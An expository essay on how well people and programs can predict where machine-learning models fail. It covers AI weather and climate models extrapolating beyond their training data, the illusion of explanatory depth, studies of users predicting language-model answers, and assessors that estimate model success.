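Ivanov, Fuentes Franco and Koenigk (2026), in *Can ML-based statistical downscaling models reliably extrapolate into the future?*, trained a neural network on a reconstruction of Europe's past weather. They applied it to a global model's projections and compared the results with those of a physical model of the region. With low emissions, the two agreed well up to 2100. With high emissions, the network began to diverge modestly from the physical model once the region had warmed about 2 °C beyond the conditions in the training data, typically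 between 2060 and 2080. The divergence was greatest in summer, while the winter trends stayed close. When the researchers added some simulated future data to the training set, the network followed the warming much better.

A likely reason the seasons differ is that a warm winter day in 2070 resembles many past days in spring or autumn, whereas a very hot summer day may resemble none. If so, this is the same asymmetry that O'Gorman and Dwyer found between latitudes. One way to check would be to train a network without the historical summers and test it on them. The 2 °C is where the network and the physical models begin to disagree, which may not be where the network becomes wrong.

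### Disturbing a weather forecast

Weather forecasters can check their predictions within days, but some of the most important weather is rare. Since 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have rivalled physical forecasting models. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether one of these networks, Pangu-Weather, had learned anything like the physics of the atmosphere or only which weather patterns tend to follow others.

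They started from the average atmosphere of a season, m, which is smoother than the weather on any real day and so unlike anything in the training data. If N(x) is the network's forecast from the state x, they calculated each new state as

N(x) − (N(m) − m) + f.

The term in brackets is the change that the network would predict for the average atmosphere. Subtracting it keeps that atmosphere unchanged, so any change that does occur must come from a disturbance the researchers add. The disturbance can be a change to the starting state or a steady push f, such as heating. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards much as they do in the real atmosphere. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented this.

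In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure in one area of a weather model's atmosphere, about 5 km up, and left the air at rest. Air began to flow towards the low pressure and gradually turned to the right, until after six hours it was flowing around the low, as the Earth's rotation makes it do in the northern hemisphere. In another experiment, they placed weak low-pressure systems of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Those less than about 5 hectopascals below normal pressure did not intensify, but stronger ones intensified rapidly. When the researchers removed all the moisture, which real hurricanes also need, a storm that had rapidly intensified before died out.

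Past weather records, however long, could not have provided a test with completely dry air. A strict distance measure would have rejected all of these starting states as unfamiliar, yet the network responded sensibly to them. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier research only in general terms, not with a physical model run from the same starting states. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) reports a problem that a general comparison could miss. In the same network's ordinary forecasts, the winds became too weak and increasingly inconsistent with the pressure as the forecast went further ahead. This is a failure of physical consistency, one of Jebeile and colleagues' five criteria, and evidently the network can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong.

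Sun and colleagues, in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), applied the idea of the differential split-sample test to the strongest storms. They trained versions of a network called FourCastNet with and without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, and tested them on category 5 storms. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting them in that basin, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins.

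Newer models forecast cyclones better in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones and found improvements in several respects. The two in operational use outperformed the leading European physical forecasting system by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, these models' training data included strong cyclones, which Sun and colleagues had withheld from theirs. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about storms like those of recent decades, but they still have little evidence about a storm stronger than any in the training data.

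Researchers can also use a weather model to search for such storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions that would make it turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did before it struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower, so it was considerably more intense. The method resembles the search for adversarial examples, so the storm could be a real possibility or an artefact of the model. Running a physical model from the same altered starting conditions would be a good way to check.

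## Do people who have used a model know where it will fail?

Withholding data or disturbing a model takes effort, and most users never do either. They rely on the sense of where the model works that they have picked up by using it. The driver who has consulted the formula every morning for a year may feel sure when to trust it. This confidence is good evidence only if people who feel they understand something usually do.

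### The feeling of understanding

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they had to write an explanation in which each step led to the next, answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Between these tasks, they rated again how well they had understood the item at the start.

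*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Psychologists call this overestimation of one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so they weren't simply overconfident about everything.

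Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand devices. They may think they remember how a device works when they can only work it out with the device in front of them. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that they also know how brakes work. People seldom have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom discover that they can't. They also don't know in advance what a full explanation would contain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that the question "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. If participants at first rated how well they could operate a can opener, part of the drop in their ratings may come from realising what the question meant.

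Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the same illusion. The feeling of understanding is useful because it helps people judge when they know enough to stop searching, but it is fallible. Learning the mathematics and assumptions of a complicated model is a real achievement, and the target may be difficult to study in any other way, as with many things economists try to explain. Scientists who use such models therefore have particular reason to be careful not to mistake a good grasp of the model for a good grasp of the world. Kuorikoski (2009), in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, finds the same confusion in the debate over whether simulations provide as much understanding as models that people can solve with pen and paper.

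Both philosophers want to replace the feeling of understanding with explicit criteria. Ylikoski observes that science outgrew the limits of individual judgement partly because scientists stated their claims explicitly, in forms that others could inspect, and criticised them in public. They could do the same with explanations, for example by stating exactly which contrast an explanation is meant to account for, or by rewriting it as a deductive argument to expose hidden assumptions. Ylikoski doubts that practice will easily make the feeling itself reliable, since research on reading shows that people find it hard to learn to judge their own comprehension. But scientists who test their understanding in public depend less on the feeling.

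### Predicting before running

For a model, the most direct public test is a prediction that somebody writes down before running it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends something similar for science in general, namely preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and plans before they collect data. A user can apply the idea to a model in four steps:

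1. Choose new cases without looking at the model's outputs for them.
2. For each case, write down what the model will output, or how likely the output is to be accurate enough for the purpose.
3. Run the model, and find out the true values if the prediction was about accuracy.
4. Score the predictions and compare them with those of a simple rule.

Predicting the output tests a person's understanding of the model, while predicting its accuracy tests their knowledge of its domain of validity.

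The Brier score is a common way to score predictions about accuracy. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that output i is accurate enough, and vᵢ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, the score for n cases is

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − vᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula has been within five minutes on eight of every ten trips so far. On the next ten trips it is again right eight times, and both failures are morning trips to the school. Three forecasters wrote down their predictions beforehand:

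| Forecaster | Predicted chance that the formula is within five minutes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule based on the past record | 80% for every trip | 0.16 |
| The driver, who has used the formula for a year | 95% for every trip | 0.18 |
| A neighbour who knows about the queue at the school | 90% for most trips, 20% for the two school trips | 0.02 |

The driver expected every trip to go well and was right about eight of them, which is unimpressive compared with the rule. The neighbour has hardly used the formula but knows something about the road.

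### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new ones. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted its output for an altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

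The researchers balanced the inputs so that half of the network's answers were wrong. Otherwise students could have done well by judging the reviews themselves, without knowing anything about the network.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum to show which features matter most there. Anchor gives a rule under which the answer will probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows changes that would reverse the answer. The composite combines all four. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the answers about reviews and 71% of those about income. The table shows how much each explanation changed these percentages and how highly the students rated it on a scale from 1 to 7.

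| Explanation | Change for reviews (points) | Change for income (points) | Average rating (reviews, income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8, 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9, 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5, 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5, 5.1 |

The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's gain on income was clear. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, only the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test was clear. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore clear, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual standard of significance. The students' ratings didn't predict whether they would get an answer right, although the data don't rule out a weak relationship. Asking users whether an explanation is helpful is therefore a poor substitute for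 testing them.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

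Accuracy depended on how the researchers changed the question. When only a word like "all" or "some" changed, people predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers correctly, even without an explanation. Many of them succeeded on these close variants by assuming that the answer would stay the same. When the new question reversed an assumption of the first, they got only 36% right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from chance. Their written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. A persuasive but irrelevant detail could lead them to abandon a correct prediction.

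Studies with people are hard to scale up, so researchers now often ask other language models to make the predictions, with mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves improved these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and that the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from ordinary explanations of the mistakes and oddities they studied. After they trained models on the results of prompt edits, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confidently worded, specific and often wrong.

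*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a predictor model can make predictions without using the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't necessarily show that the explanation was useful. Such predictors are also poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model and the human participants gave the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time.

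### What people infer from a correct answer

People use language models for more tasks than anyone can test, so they judge whether a model will answer correctly by generalising from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

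For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer did not change people's estimates. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't seem relevant to arithmetic. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. Their revisions were regular enough that a small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well which pairs would lead to a revision.

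An example from the same paper shows how a more capable model can do worse in use because people misjudge what it can do. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose people have 100 questions of each of the three kinds. They notice that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The second model's success with multivariable calculus convinces them that it can do all mathematics, so they give it all 300 questions, and it gets a third of them wrong.

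To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored people's beliefs with the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimated probability that it is right, and α is the cost of relying on a wrong answer compared with the benefit of relying on a right one. A user should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that 1 is the maximum.

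| Model | User requires 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

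The gap at 99% is small, though, and easy to misread. When α is 99, wrong answers dominate both the score and the rescaling, so the result is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong, and making fewer mistakes barely improves it. Judging by the scores, people would give both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions they get wrong. So people were slightly more misled about GPT-4's mistakes, but they wouldn't necessarily encounter more of them. The beliefs in this calculation also came from the small model that imitates the participants, not from the participants themselves.

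### Mistakes on easy questions

People expect a model that can solve hard problems to solve easy ones too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this expectation on 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers rated each question's difficulty with measures that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum.

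The models did worse on questions that people find harder, so a user's sense of difficulty is a useful guide. But users could count on a right answer at almost no level of difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions of low to medium difficulty. GPT-4's improvements over GPT-3.5 were mostly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues mention models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when a user types "Add 3913 and 92". These models may succeed if the user writes the same sum with a plus sign.

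The newer models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, also failed differently. They more often gave a plausible wrong answer, whereas the older models often gave no usable answer, which made the failure obvious. In a separate study, people who judged whether answers were correct often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognise as hard. They rarely made this mistake with easy additions and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to check.

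The tests did not cover models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and such models have since eliminated many of these errors. Sato's tests of GPT-5.2 showed that some of the unevenness remains. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) still treats such local, unexpected errors as a central problem for users, because users can tell little from a high average accuracy about whether the model will answer their next question correctly.

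People's sense of difficulty also still helps predict where models will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on experiments that people had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. This is an average over many questions, though, and Zhou and colleagues found the same average tendency in models that still made errors on easy questions.

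### Programs that predict success

A program might be able to predict which questions a model will get right, even if people can't. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, call such a program an assessor. It estimates the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, without using the model's answer. The user can then withhold the risky questions from the model or give them to a person.

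Predictability can matter more than average performance. If a car always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, its driver can take over after dark. The driver of a car that detects more pedestrians overall but fails at random never knows when to take over. But predictability alone isn't enough, because a model that always fails is also predictable.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore measure the two together. The user chooses a tolerable error rate and accepts only questions for which the assessor's estimate is above a cut-off. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions the user can accept this way without exceeding that error rate among them. It measures roughly how much of a model's domain of validity somebody can identify in advance.

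Suppose a model answers ten questions, with invented results, and an assessor has ranked them from the safest to the riskiest:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

A user who accepts all ten answers gets 30% errors. If the user can tolerate 20%, the region contains the first seven questions, because one error in seven is 14% and accepting the eighth answer would raise the rate to 25%. At a tolerance of 10%, the region shrinks to the first four. The model's accuracy is 70% in both cases. A different assessor might rank the questions differently, so the region depends on the assessor as well as the model.

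The researchers used a large collection of exam questions to train 12 simple assessors for each of 41 language models. Each assessor predicted from a question's wording alone whether the model would answer it correctly. Most were hardly better than guessing, and some were worse. The best model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a large share of the questions at an error rate of 20%. At 10% they could accept far fewer, and below 5% almost none. The share was also smaller when the researchers used the same assessors on a different collection of questions, so the assessors also have a limited domain of validity.

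These assessors were deliberately basic, and better information might improve them. Huang and colleagues, for example, made better predictions about unfamiliar inputs by using a network's internal features. Another approach is to describe what each question requires. ADeLe, the system behind *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), rates questions on shared scales for the knowledge and kinds of thinking they demand. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains, researchers run a model on the rated questions, relate its failures to the demands, and train an assessor to predict success on a new question before the model answers it. Users can also read the ratings to learn which demands tend to make the model fail.

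A language model can also be asked to predict whether it will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

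*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines how to score such predictions fairly. At each step t, an AI agent states a confidence that should match

P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where Y is 1 if the agent finally completes the task and hₜ is everything that has happened so far. The paper uses final success because many different actions can be reasonable at one step. It also warns that a single score over all steps and tasks mixes real foresight with other things. An agent that is always confident on easy tasks and doubtful on hard ones could get a good score without ever noticing that its current attempt had gone wrong. The same problem affects tests of people, who may predict a model's failures well just by recognising hard questions.

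### Does experience help?

The results about people may not apply to experienced users. Participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw one answer from a model whose name they didn't know, and Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts. Someone who has used the same model every day for months has far more to go on. Vafa and colleagues expect that people's generalisations may change as they get to know language models better.

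There is some evidence that they do. Students in Hase and Bansal's forward test correctly predicted about 70% of the networks' answers after studying only 16 examples, compared with about 50% for guessing. But every student saw the examples, so we can't tell how much they learned from them. Predicting when GPT-4 will succeed seems to be harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a public challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than random guessing.

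Experience can only teach users about failures they notice. The driver finds out at the end of each trip whether the formula was right, but people often ask a language model about things they don't know, and Zhou and colleagues found that they accept many wrong answers. If they never check the answers, a year of use may only make them more confident. Users also choose their questions, and someone who gives a model only the work they already trust it with learns nothing about how it handles other tasks, including any it could do well.

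Even a user who checks every answer can miss a rare failure. If a model gets 1% of some kind of question wrong, the chance of seeing no error in 50 questions is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The user might reasonably come to trust the model with such questions, which is fine if they are about planning a holiday but not if they are about drug doses. When the developers replace the model, some of what the user has learned may no longer apply.

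*Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make the illusion worse, because people tend to feel that they know whatever they can easily look up or ask about.

Feedback may still help if people use it deliberately. Barkan and colleagues gave language models records of their own earlier failures. Some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others did not. People may differ in the same way, and an experiment could test this. New and long-standing users of a model would write down their predictions before running it, and only half of each group would learn the results along the way. The test should also include kinds of questions that no participant had tried before. If the experienced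 users did better only on familiar kinds of questions, they would have learned where the model had failed, but not enough about why it failed to predict its other failures.
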